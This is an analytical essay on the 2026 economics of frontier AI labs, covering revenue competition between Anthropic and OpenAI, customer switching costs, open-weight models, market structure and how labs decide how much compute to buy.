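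The difference also explains why many reports in September put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion, which was an attempt to count its sales by Anthropic's method. Counted that way, the two companies were almost level at the end of September, with Anthropic at about $71 billion and OpenAI at about $70 billion. Anthropic then added $10 billion in a month while OpenAI's revenue stayed flat. If the $70 billion figure was accurate, Anthropic's real lead in revenue is about 16%, not the 62% implied by the headline figures.

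Suppose both labs spend the same share of their revenue on compute, and each lab's compute grows fourfold a year. A 62% lead in revenue would then put the leader about four months ahead in compute, and a 16% lead only a little over one month.

OpenAI's early lead in users and compute did not give it the largest revenue. Futurum Group attributes Anthropic's growth mainly to businesses and to Claude Code. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. A company whose programmers run agents all day can spend far more than someone who asks a chatbot a few questions, so OpenAI's lead in users was partly in a different market from the one driving Anthropic's growth.

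OpenAI's larger fleet of chips was still useful, though. Anthropic was so short of compute that it had to rent a data centre from SpaceX, and Epoch AI suspects it paid a large premium. With more chips, Anthropic might have overtaken OpenAI sooner. But it already had a large fleet of its own and one of the best models, so its success shows that one frontier lab can overtake another, which is much easier than joining them from outside.

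### How firmly the leader holds its customers

Anthropic's own lead was in doubt within months. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. That was a sharp slowdown from the previous quarter, when revenue more than doubled. OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50%, to $10 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes this growth to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled after July, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

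Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slowdown mostly on its models. People disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, the rules on keeping customers' data made Fable less attractive, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the summer.

OpenAI stopped growing in October and November. Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that its revenue was 20% below what the company had hoped for, largely because GPT-6.2 disappointed customers. That can't be the whole explanation, since Epoch AI still treated the older GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's best model in its 11 November newsletter. But GPT-6.2 tied for the top score on Epoch's index, so if it disappointed customers, a top score doesn't guarantee sales.

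These swings were mostly in new spending, and neither company's total revenue fell. At least 89% of Anthropic's revenue in October came from spending that did not exist at the start of the year, so its success depended far more on winning new business than on keeping existing business. Once the market grows more slowly, existing customers will account for more of total revenue, and whatever keeps them from leaving will matter more.

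### What makes switching hard

Integration work is probably the biggest obstacle to switching. A large company that has put one AI tool through legal review and connected it to internal software would have to repeat some of that work to adopt a rival's tool. Employees also learn how to get good results from a particular model.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on one lab's model and would have to spend $50,000 to switch to a rival that is 20% cheaper. Switching would save $200,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in three months. If the rival's price advantage lasted only seven weeks, the company would save about $27,000, which is less than the cost of switching. Switching costs of this size protect a lab that falls behind for a few weeks, but not one that stays behind for a year.

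Better AI should also make it easier for customers to switch models. Amodei gave the example of a company that has to rewrite an old program before it can use Claude. He noted that Claude can do the rewriting, though someone still has to tell it to. A rival's model could do the same for a customer who wanted to leave Claude. Cloud providers also make switching easier. Amazon sells both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so a customer of one can try the other without signing up with a new supplier.

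Stored data could give customers a stronger reason to stay. An assistant that has worked with someone for years may have stored details of their projects and preferences that a replacement would have to learn again. But most of this data is text, which customers can often export and give to another model. If future models learn on the job in a way that changes the model itself, customers might not be able to take that knowledge elsewhere. The first lab to sell such a model could keep its customers much more easily than any lab can now.

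Contracts have protected Anthropic very little. In its S-1, the company warns that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than it earned in the second quarter alone. It is trying to change this by offering lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Amodei told Patel that business revenue is less fickle than consumer revenue. He may be right, but businesses also check whether they are getting value for money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40% had seen AI cut costs by less than 10%. Disappointed customers may buy less AI from every provider.

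Trust helps established suppliers, since a bank is unlikely to hand its records to a lab it has never heard of. But trust doesn't favour any one well-known lab for long, and cautious customers have reasons to avoid relying on a single supplier. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) draws that lesson from the prospectus.

AI models have only weak network effects, so a model becomes only slightly more useful to each person as more people use it. Amodei contrasts AI with Facebook, whose network effects let it become a monopoly. Someone who asks Claude to fix a program gains almost nothing when a neighbour does the same. Users may benefit indirectly, because developers build more tools for popular models and a lab can learn from how people use its products.

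### What first-mover research predicts

The management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery set out the standard account of early advantage in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). A company that enters a market first can benefit in three main ways. It can build a technological lead through experience or patents, take scarce assets before others can, and win customers who later find it difficult or expensive to switch.

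In AI, technological leads have lasted months, and switching costs look modest. Scarce assets protect a leader best, because a lab that has ordered chips, memory and electricity years ahead leaves less for others. But launching a product first doesn't guarantee that a lab will secure these assets first. Although OpenAI launched ChatGPT first, Anthropic has since committed to more compute.

Lieberman and Montgomery also listed the disadvantages of going first. Followers can copy the pioneer's work at lower cost, wait until it is clear what customers want, and exploit changes in technology that the pioneer is slow to respond to. All three apply to AI. DeepSeek reproduced reasoning models without having to find out whether they would work, and Anthropic could see how people used ChatGPT before it built its business around coding agents.

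Lieberman and Montgomery's account of first-mover advantage fits AI badly in two ways. First, it mostly concerns companies that enter a market once and then defend their position. AI labs replace their main product every few months, which keeps giving customers new reasons to compare suppliers, so being first in 2022 counts for little. Second, an AI model can help design its successor. In chemicals, experience with making a product can lower the cost of making more of it, but the product doesn't help design the next plant. If the help from AI models becomes strong enough and rivals can't get it, going first could be worth far more than in the industries Lieberman and Montgomery studied.

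### Cheap open models

Open-weight models give customers another way to leave, because any cloud company can run them and customers need not depend on the developer for service or prices. According to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, American start-ups and large companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also warn that removing the models later would take years, which suggests that switching becomes harder once a company has built a model into its systems.

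Chinese developers have earned relatively little from this popularity. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese firms make money directly from consumer apps, access to models, licences, and work for businesses and governments, and indirectly from cloud services and advertising. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own chips may pay the developer nothing.

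Open models can therefore hurt the leaders without making the followers rich. They limit what a frontier lab can charge for tasks that an open model also does well, though less so for the hardest work. If open models stay four to seven months behind, a lab has about that long to earn high margins from each new ability. The followers collect too little revenue from their models to pay for as many chips as a frontier lab has. Some have other resources, such as Alibaba's cloud business, but export controls limit how many good chips they can buy.

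The countries that use AI models most widely may gain the most, even if others develop them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this has happened before with general-purpose technologies, which improve work in many industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools through more of its economy and became the leading industrial power. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its strength in consumer electronics and memory chips, but it did not. Ding points out that American industry used computers more widely. He attributes such differences largely to education, since a new technology spreads faster in a country with many competent engineers than in one with only a few brilliant inventors.

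If Ding's theory is right, the examples the House chairs cite may be less of a loss for America than they appear. If American companies become more productive by using Chinese models, the American economy gains, even if American labs lose sales to the Chinese labs that invented them.

Ding's theory is about countries, though, so it is little help in predicting which company will earn the most. A frontier lab earns only what its customers pay, which can be far less than what they gain. Machine tools and computers also took decades to spread, which was long enough to train new generations of engineers. A five-year transition would be too short for that, and AI may itself supply many of the skills that users lack. None of the technologies Ding studied could take over the research that improved it. If AI does, a country that is slow to use AI in ordinary businesses could still pull ahead by using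 it intensively in a few laboratories.

### A stable market of three or four companies

Amodei compares AI with cloud computing, where three or four companies share the market, because both are hard to enter. Few investors would want to fund a newcomer, even with $100 billion to spend, because they would be betting that it could do everything the established companies do, and its entry would lower profits for everybody.

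He compared the result to a Cournot equilibrium, named after the French economist who described it. Each company chooses how much to produce, knowing that extra supply will lower the market price. With only a few companies, prices stay above costs even if they don't collude. For identical companies, the standard result is:

profit margin = 1 ÷ (number of companies × price sensitivity)

Here the margin is the share of the price left after the cost of supplying one more unit, and price sensitivity is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If the sensitivity is 1.5, the margin is 22% with three companies, 17% with four and 7% with ten.

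Cournot's model fits AI in that labs order compute well ahead and then sell what it can produce. But it doesn't easily give margins as high as in Amodei's example, where $50 billion of inference brings in $150 billion, a margin of 67%. For three identical companies to earn that margin, price sensitivity would have to be only 0.5, meaning that a 10% price cut would raise total use by about 5%. Differences between AI models allow higher margins, and Amodei thinks these models differ more than cloud services do. A shortage of chips also keeps prices up. If the labs ever have more chips than they need, they may compete on price instead. That can push margins close to zero, even with two companies, if customers see no difference between their models.

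Patel objected that the three leading labs were not making money. Amodei replied that each model was profitable by itself. A model might cost $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run, and bring in $4 billion, but the lab would lose money because it was already spending $10 billion on the next one. He said labs would become profitable once training costs stopped growing so fast. Patel pointed out that customers pay high prices only because the alternatives are worse. A lab that stopped improving its models might stay profitable for two months, so it would have to keep improving them to keep making money.

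The evidence since February supports Amodei in part. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter. But OpenAI is still losing billions. Patel's point also explains why Anthropic spends so much more on research than on serving customers. Without that research, it would lose its margins.

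Patel's broader reply was that few technologies seem to spread as quickly as better AI algorithms, and that AI research depends heavily on intellectual ability, which advanced AI would make abundant. The rapid spread of reasoning models supports him. But followers who know the leaders' methods still need chips to use them. For now, Patel's argument is stronger against the claim that any one lab will stay ahead than against the claim that a small group of labs will, and Amodei was defending only the second claim.

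Patel's reply built on an objection Amodei had already raised to his own forecast. If AI models can build new AI models, that ability could spread throughout the economy until anyone could build anything and no company had any protection from competitors. Amodei thinks this would happen long after the "country of geniuses" and would affect every industry, not just AI. The spread of this ability would remove the need for scarce expertise but wouldn't supply chips, so owners of large data centres could keep an advantage after the labs had lost theirs.

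Someone will have such an ability before it spreads. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to get AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic is thus counting on a development that its chief executive thinks could eventually leave every company without protection. Whether the development helps Anthropic in the meantime depends on how long it can keep the ability to itself, which is harder for a lab that sells its best model to pay for compute.

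## How much compute to buy, and when

A lab that wants a large new data centre in 2028 has to order it in 2026 or 2027, before it knows when AI will reach a given capability or how quickly customers will start paying for it. If the lab orders too little, it has to turn customers away or take chips from its researchers. If it orders too much, it has to pay for chips that earn little or nothing.

### Amodei's trillion-dollar example

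Dario Amodei talked through this decision in the February 2026 interview with Patel. Anthropic had started the year with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To prepare, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year starting at the end of 2027, and would owe $5 trillion over five years.

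Amodei would not order enough compute for $1 trillion in revenue. If revenue came to $800 billion instead, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew only fivefold a year, or if the growth came a year late. He therefore buys enough compute for revenue in the hundreds of billions and accepts the risk of having too little.

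These three mistakes differ greatly in size. With revenue of $800 billion, Anthropic would be $200 billion short in the first year. With two years of fivefold growth, revenue would be $250 billion and the shortfall $750 billion. A one-year delay would leave revenue at $100 billion and the shortfall at $900 billion.

The $800 billion case is ruinous only because the lab in the example spends all its expected revenue on compute. In Amodei's other example, a lab spends $100 billion on compute and has $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a lab expecting $1 trillion would order about $670 billion of compute, which it could still pay for with revenue of $800 billion. A one-year delay would ruin it, so an error in the date matters much more than a 20% error in the revenue forecast.

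### Patel's objections

Patel found this caution hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" within a few years. He argued that a lab that had one would not need to wait for customers, because it could put the geniuses to work itself. The geniuses could start their own company if the bank JPMorgan or the drugmaker Moderna didn't want them, and the lab could also use many more of them as AI researchers.

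This would get around slow customers, but it wouldn't help if the geniuses arrived late. Amodei replied that a lab would go bankrupt if it bought compute for mid-2027 and the geniuses came in mid-2028. Even if they came on time, a lab's own drug company would have to wait for clinical trials, for which Patel allowed a year, and the lab would have to pay for its data centres in the meantime.

Patel's question has had more force since November, when Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But faster research doesn't immediately bring in revenue, so a company can expect research to speed up soon and still worry about paying its bills.

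Amodei also asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. As a rough estimate, going from $300 billion to $1 trillion is about 1.7 doublings of compute. If each doubling adds at most 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the extra $700 billion a year adds at most 12 points, or about ten months of progress at the recent pace. A lab would struggle to earn the extra money back from customers, but it might still consider the money well spent if ten months were enough to dominate its rivals.

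Patel then asked why a lab with Amodei's timelines wouldn't want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei said the industry was already building on a similar scale. It was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, and at threefold growth a year this would reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, the annual cost would be $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion. Amodei's caution is therefore about how much of that compute a single company can safely promise to pay for.

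### The stocking formula

A newsagent has a similar problem. They must order tomorrow's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one, and unsold copies are worthless. The standard solution looks at the last unit ordered. If it sells, the newsagent is better off by the profit they would otherwise have missed. If it doesn't, they have lost what they paid for it. They should keep ordering until the two risks balance, which happens when:

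chance that demand stays below the order = loss from one unit too few ÷ (loss from one unit too few + loss from one unit too many)

Suppose $1 of compute earns $2 when there is a customer for it and nothing when there isn't. A lab misses $1 of profit for each $1 of compute it is short, and loses $1 for each $1 of compute it can't sell. The formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, so the lab should buy enough for its middle forecast, which has a 50% chance of covering demand. If $1 of compute earns $3 instead, each $1 of shortfall costs $2 in missed profit and the formula gives 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%. The lab should then buy enough to have a 67% chance of covering demand.

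Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion, a little over $2 for each dollar of compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In the third quarter the figure fell to about $1.70. These averages include compute used for research, but the formula uses the return on the next dollar. A lab that is turning customers away can use extra chips to serve them, and serving customers earned Anthropic nearly $7 per dollar of compute in the first half of the year. At $7 the formula gives 86%. Researchers can use any surplus chips, which raises the answer further.

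Amodei's own policy was far more cautious. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he described planning around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which demand should exceed about nine times out of ten. If $1 of compute earns $2, the formula gives 10% only when each surplus dollar of compute causes $9 of losses, so the policy makes sense only if he feared something much worse than wasted chips.

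### When demand comes a year late

The faster a lab expects to grow, the more harm a delay does. If demand grows tenfold a year but arrives a year late, the lab has a tenth of the demand it planned for, compared with a third if demand grows threefold a year. The table shows how much revenue the lab would get that year for each $1 it had committed to compute.

| Expected growth | Demand after a one-year slip | Revenue if $1 of compute was expected to earn $2 | Revenue if $1 of compute was expected to earn $3 |
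|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 10% of plan | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Threefold a year | 33% of plan | $0.67 | $1.00 |

If revenue arrives a year late, it covers a lab's compute bill only if the expected revenue per dollar of compute is at least as large as the yearly growth factor. A lab that expects to earn $3 on each dollar of compute could only just pay its bill at threefold growth. At tenfold growth, it would need to borrow or otherwise find 70 cents of every dollar it owed.

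Fast growth also makes the right purchase very sensitive to the odds. Suppose a lab can use $100 billion of compute if AI reaches some capability on time, but only $10 billion if it comes a year late, and each dollar of compute in use earns $2. Under the formula, the lab should buy $100 billion if the chance of on-time arrival is 60%, but only $10 billion if it is 40%. Forecasters disagree by far more than 20 percentage points about such dates, so two labs could both use the formula sensibly and one could order ten times as much as the other.

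The lab can do better if it can delay part of the decision. Say it buys $10 billion of compute now and pays $9 billion to reserve land and power for the rest. Once it knows whether the capability will arrive on time, it can buy the other $90 billion of compute at a 30% higher price. The table assumes a 60% chance that the capability arrives on time.

| Choice | Profit if on time | Profit if a year late | Average profit |
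|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Buy $100 billion | $100 billion | −$80 billion | $28 billion |
| Buy $10 billion and reserve room for the rest | $64 billion | $1 billion | $38.8 billion |

Buying compute in stages gives the best average outcome and avoids the disastrous loss. This result depends on two optimistic assumptions: that the lab learns the answer before it must order the chips, and that someone will still sell them.

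Waiting can also save money. Davidson estimates that, in the past, the same budget bought about 26% more compute each year. But prices can jump, as compute rents did in early 2026, so a lab that waits for better chips is betting that supply will grow faster than demand.

### Bankruptcy, rivals and resale

The stocking formula treats a loss of $80 billion as eighty times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. That is reasonable for a newsagent with a few unsold papers, who will be back in business the next morning. But a bankrupt lab would lose its staff, its chips and any part in the rest of the transition. If the lab in the example has $50 billion in reserve, it can buy at most $70 billion of compute and still survive if transformative AI arrives late, which is less than the $100 billion the formula gives.

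A lab's owners may not see it that way, because they can lose no more than they have invested. If the lab buys $100 billion of compute and the capability comes late, its owners lose the $50 billion reserve, while lenders and suppliers bear the other $30 billion of losses. The gamble therefore looks better to the owners than it is overall. Amodei told Patel that some rivals seemed not to understand the risks they were taking, but some may have understood that others would bear part of the losses.

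Competition, by contrast, is a reason to order more compute, because a customer whom a lab turns away may go to a rival and stay there. If each missing unit of compute costs the lab $1 of later profit as well as $1 now, the formula gives 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%, the same as when compute earns $3. But AI customers still switch fairly easily, so the later loss may be modest. And if every lab orders more for this reason, they may end up with more compute than customers want and have to cut prices. At $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute, the formula gives only 33%.

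A lab that can resell chips it doesn't need loses less by buying too many. If it gets back 60 cents on the dollar, a surplus unit costs 40 cents, and the formula gives 71% when compute in use earns $2. SpaceX told regulators in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if its agreements with Anthropic ended (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). That was reasonable during a shortage, but a lab is most likely to have spare chips when demand for AI is lower than everyone expected, and other labs will then be trying to sell theirs too. If the lab could recover only 10 cents, the formula would give 53%.

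A right to cancel avoids that problem, because the lab doesn't have to find a buyer. But the lab may have to give the supplier the same right. SpaceX's contracts let either side cancel, so Anthropic could lose the chips at the height of a shortage, when they would be hardest to replace. Musk said the short term had been SpaceX's idea.

### What happened to Anthropic's plan

In February, Amodei thought Anthropic had bought enough compute for a "pretty strong" year, but not for another tenfold rise in revenue. Revenue then grew at a pace of about fourteenfold a year. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for Claude Code and Cowork, another of Anthropic's work tools, surprised the company, which rushed to get capacity from SpaceX, Google and others.

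A company that plans near the 10th percentile should expect to run short most years, so running short doesn't prove that Anthropic planned badly. The cost of the shortage is what matters. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost significantly more than compute under its long contracts, and on $2 billion of charges for matching donations. If the short-term compute was just 13% more expensive, the price difference alone was as large as the loss.

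Most of that compute probably came from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid the company about $5.03 billion in the third quarter.

These late purchases hurt Anthropic's profits but may still have been worthwhile. Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 if ordered early and $1.50 if bought late, and earns $2 either way. Ordering too little costs the lab only the extra 50 cents per unit, and the formula gives 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or 33%. A cautious early order makes much more sense when the lab can buy more later. But the lab can buy late only if another company has chips to spare, as SpaceX did.

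The third quarter also complicates Amodei's claim to Patel that labs make profits when they underestimate demand and losses when they overestimate it. In his account, a lab splits a fixed stock of chips between customers and research according to demand, so unexpected customers bring in money and leave less compute for researchers. The second quarter fits this well. In the third, Anthropic bought more chips instead of taking as much compute from research, and it made a loss even though it had underestimated demand.

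### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The table shows the largest cloud contracts in Anthropic's autumn 2026 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and those for SpaceX come from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic could pay less |
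|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It must make up the difference if it spends less than the minimum, with some exceptions |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
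| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other |

Anthropic could end its SpaceX contract fairly cheaply. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month, so 90 days' notice will cost about $9 billion. Anthropic has no similar way out of the $276.2 billion it has promised the other three.

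Anthropic has also started arranging data centres of its own, under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the sites, and Anthropic rents the compute. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic is doing this partly to rely less on suppliers that are also competitors. It has software that moves its work between different suppliers' chips, which should help if a supplier delivers late.

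Google's minimum rose by almost $7 billion in the week between two versions of the filing, and by 10 November Anthropic's total commitments had reached $900.9 billion. These commitments run past 2030, whereas the trillion dollars that Amodei had refused to risk was for a single year. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which averages about $106 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue, at an annual rate of $81 billion in October, would need to rise by only about 30% to cover that, though the company has many other costs. Agreements without a fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). If all of that fell due by the end of 2030, the average would be nearly $150 billion a year.

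Some of the total may never come due. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion, about a quarter of the commitments at the start of November, was for agreements that could already be terminated or still had conditions to meet. Only $4.3 billion of that falls in the first year. This seems too little to include SpaceX's contracts, whose notice periods hadn't opened, so Anthropic may have more room to cut back than these figures suggest.

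Some of the conditions concern whether suppliers can raise money to build. If investors turned against AI, some data centres might never open, and Anthropic wouldn't have to pay for them. Losing that capacity would help Anthropic if its sales were weak too, but hurt it if customers still wanted more than it could supply.

For now, Anthropic could survive a bad year. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Sean calculates that this was 2.1 times what it owed over the next twelve months. Its stock-market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, who were also due to sell shares under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

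### OpenAI's and Meta's bets

OpenAI has been less cautious. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July it had raised the figure to $750 billion to give its models an edge while compute was scarce, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that a presentation from the same month put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion. That figure may include spending that the other two leave out.

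Anthropic's total commitments are larger than OpenAI's, but OpenAI plans to spend more before 2031. OpenAI's planned $750 billion comes to $150 billion a year, more than twice its current revenue even using Anthropic's method of counting revenue. Anthropic's fixed commitments average 1.3 times its revenue.

OpenAI expected revenue to rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% growth a year. If growth were steady, revenue over the five years would total about $760 billion, less than the $856 billion for compute and infrastructure. OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion in cash over the period, with partners financing much of the construction. The plan makes sense only if the compute keeps producing returns after 2030.

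A one-year delay would be expensive even at this slower growth. If OpenAI's revenue stayed flat in 2027 and then grew as planned, the company would take in about $310 billion less by the end of 2030. With costs unchanged, it would need more than twice as much cash. A lab can't count on investors to provide the extra cash, because the delay itself may frighten them. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. That is less than half of the $45 billion OpenAI expects to burn in 2026, according to *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026).

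Meta can take more risk because advertising revenue covers its costs. In February it planned capital spending of up to $135 billion for 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026). It also loses less by buying too many chips, because it can use spare ones to choose which posts and advertisements to show. If a surplus dollar of compute adds 50 cents to advertising profits and a dollar in full use would earn $2, the formula gives 67% instead of 50%. But Meta sells much less AI to outside customers than Anthropic or OpenAI, so a shortage would cost it less. Its own money is also limited. In October it sought up to $95 billion from a share offering to finance AI, Radar Digital reported.

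### Matching spending to the length of the transition

Buying in stages works only if the transition lasts longer than a data centre takes to build. If AI went from doing much of the work humans do to far surpassing them in a few months, a lab would have to rely on the chips it already had. Over three years, it could place one or two more rounds of orders after seeing how revenue responded, and over ten years it could adjust its purchases many times.

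No lab knows how long the transition will take, and underestimating it carries different risks from overestimating it. A lab that buys compute for a transition of months may go bankrupt or be left with many old chips if the transition takes ten years. A lab that plans for ten years will still be solvent if the transition takes months, but it may get its compute too late to matter. A sensible lab would probably plan mainly for about three years, buy as much early compute as it could still afford if revenue came a year late, and reserve sites and power for more.

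The table sets out what a lab should favour in each case and the assumption behind each choice.

| Spending | Transition of months | About three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early compute | High priority, assuming new data centres would open too late to help | Medium, assuming compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, so that today's chips are under 2% of the fleet by the end | Low, assuming the lab replaces its chips at least once before the end |
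| Staged compute | Low, assuming the lab cannot get more chips before the transition is over | High, assuming revenue shows how much to order while there is still time to build | High, assuming supply grows more slowly, so that a lead in compute lasts longer once a lab has it |
| Hiring | Low once the transition starts, assuming AI takes over the choice of research problems almost at once | High for the few people who choose problems well, assuming AI is slower to learn this than to design experiments | High throughout, assuming AI research still needs people for most of the decade |
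| Products | Low, assuming chips are worth more in research than in serving customers | High, assuming revenue arrives soon enough to pay for the next round of compute | High, assuming organisations adopt AI slowly and tend to keep tools they have built into their work |
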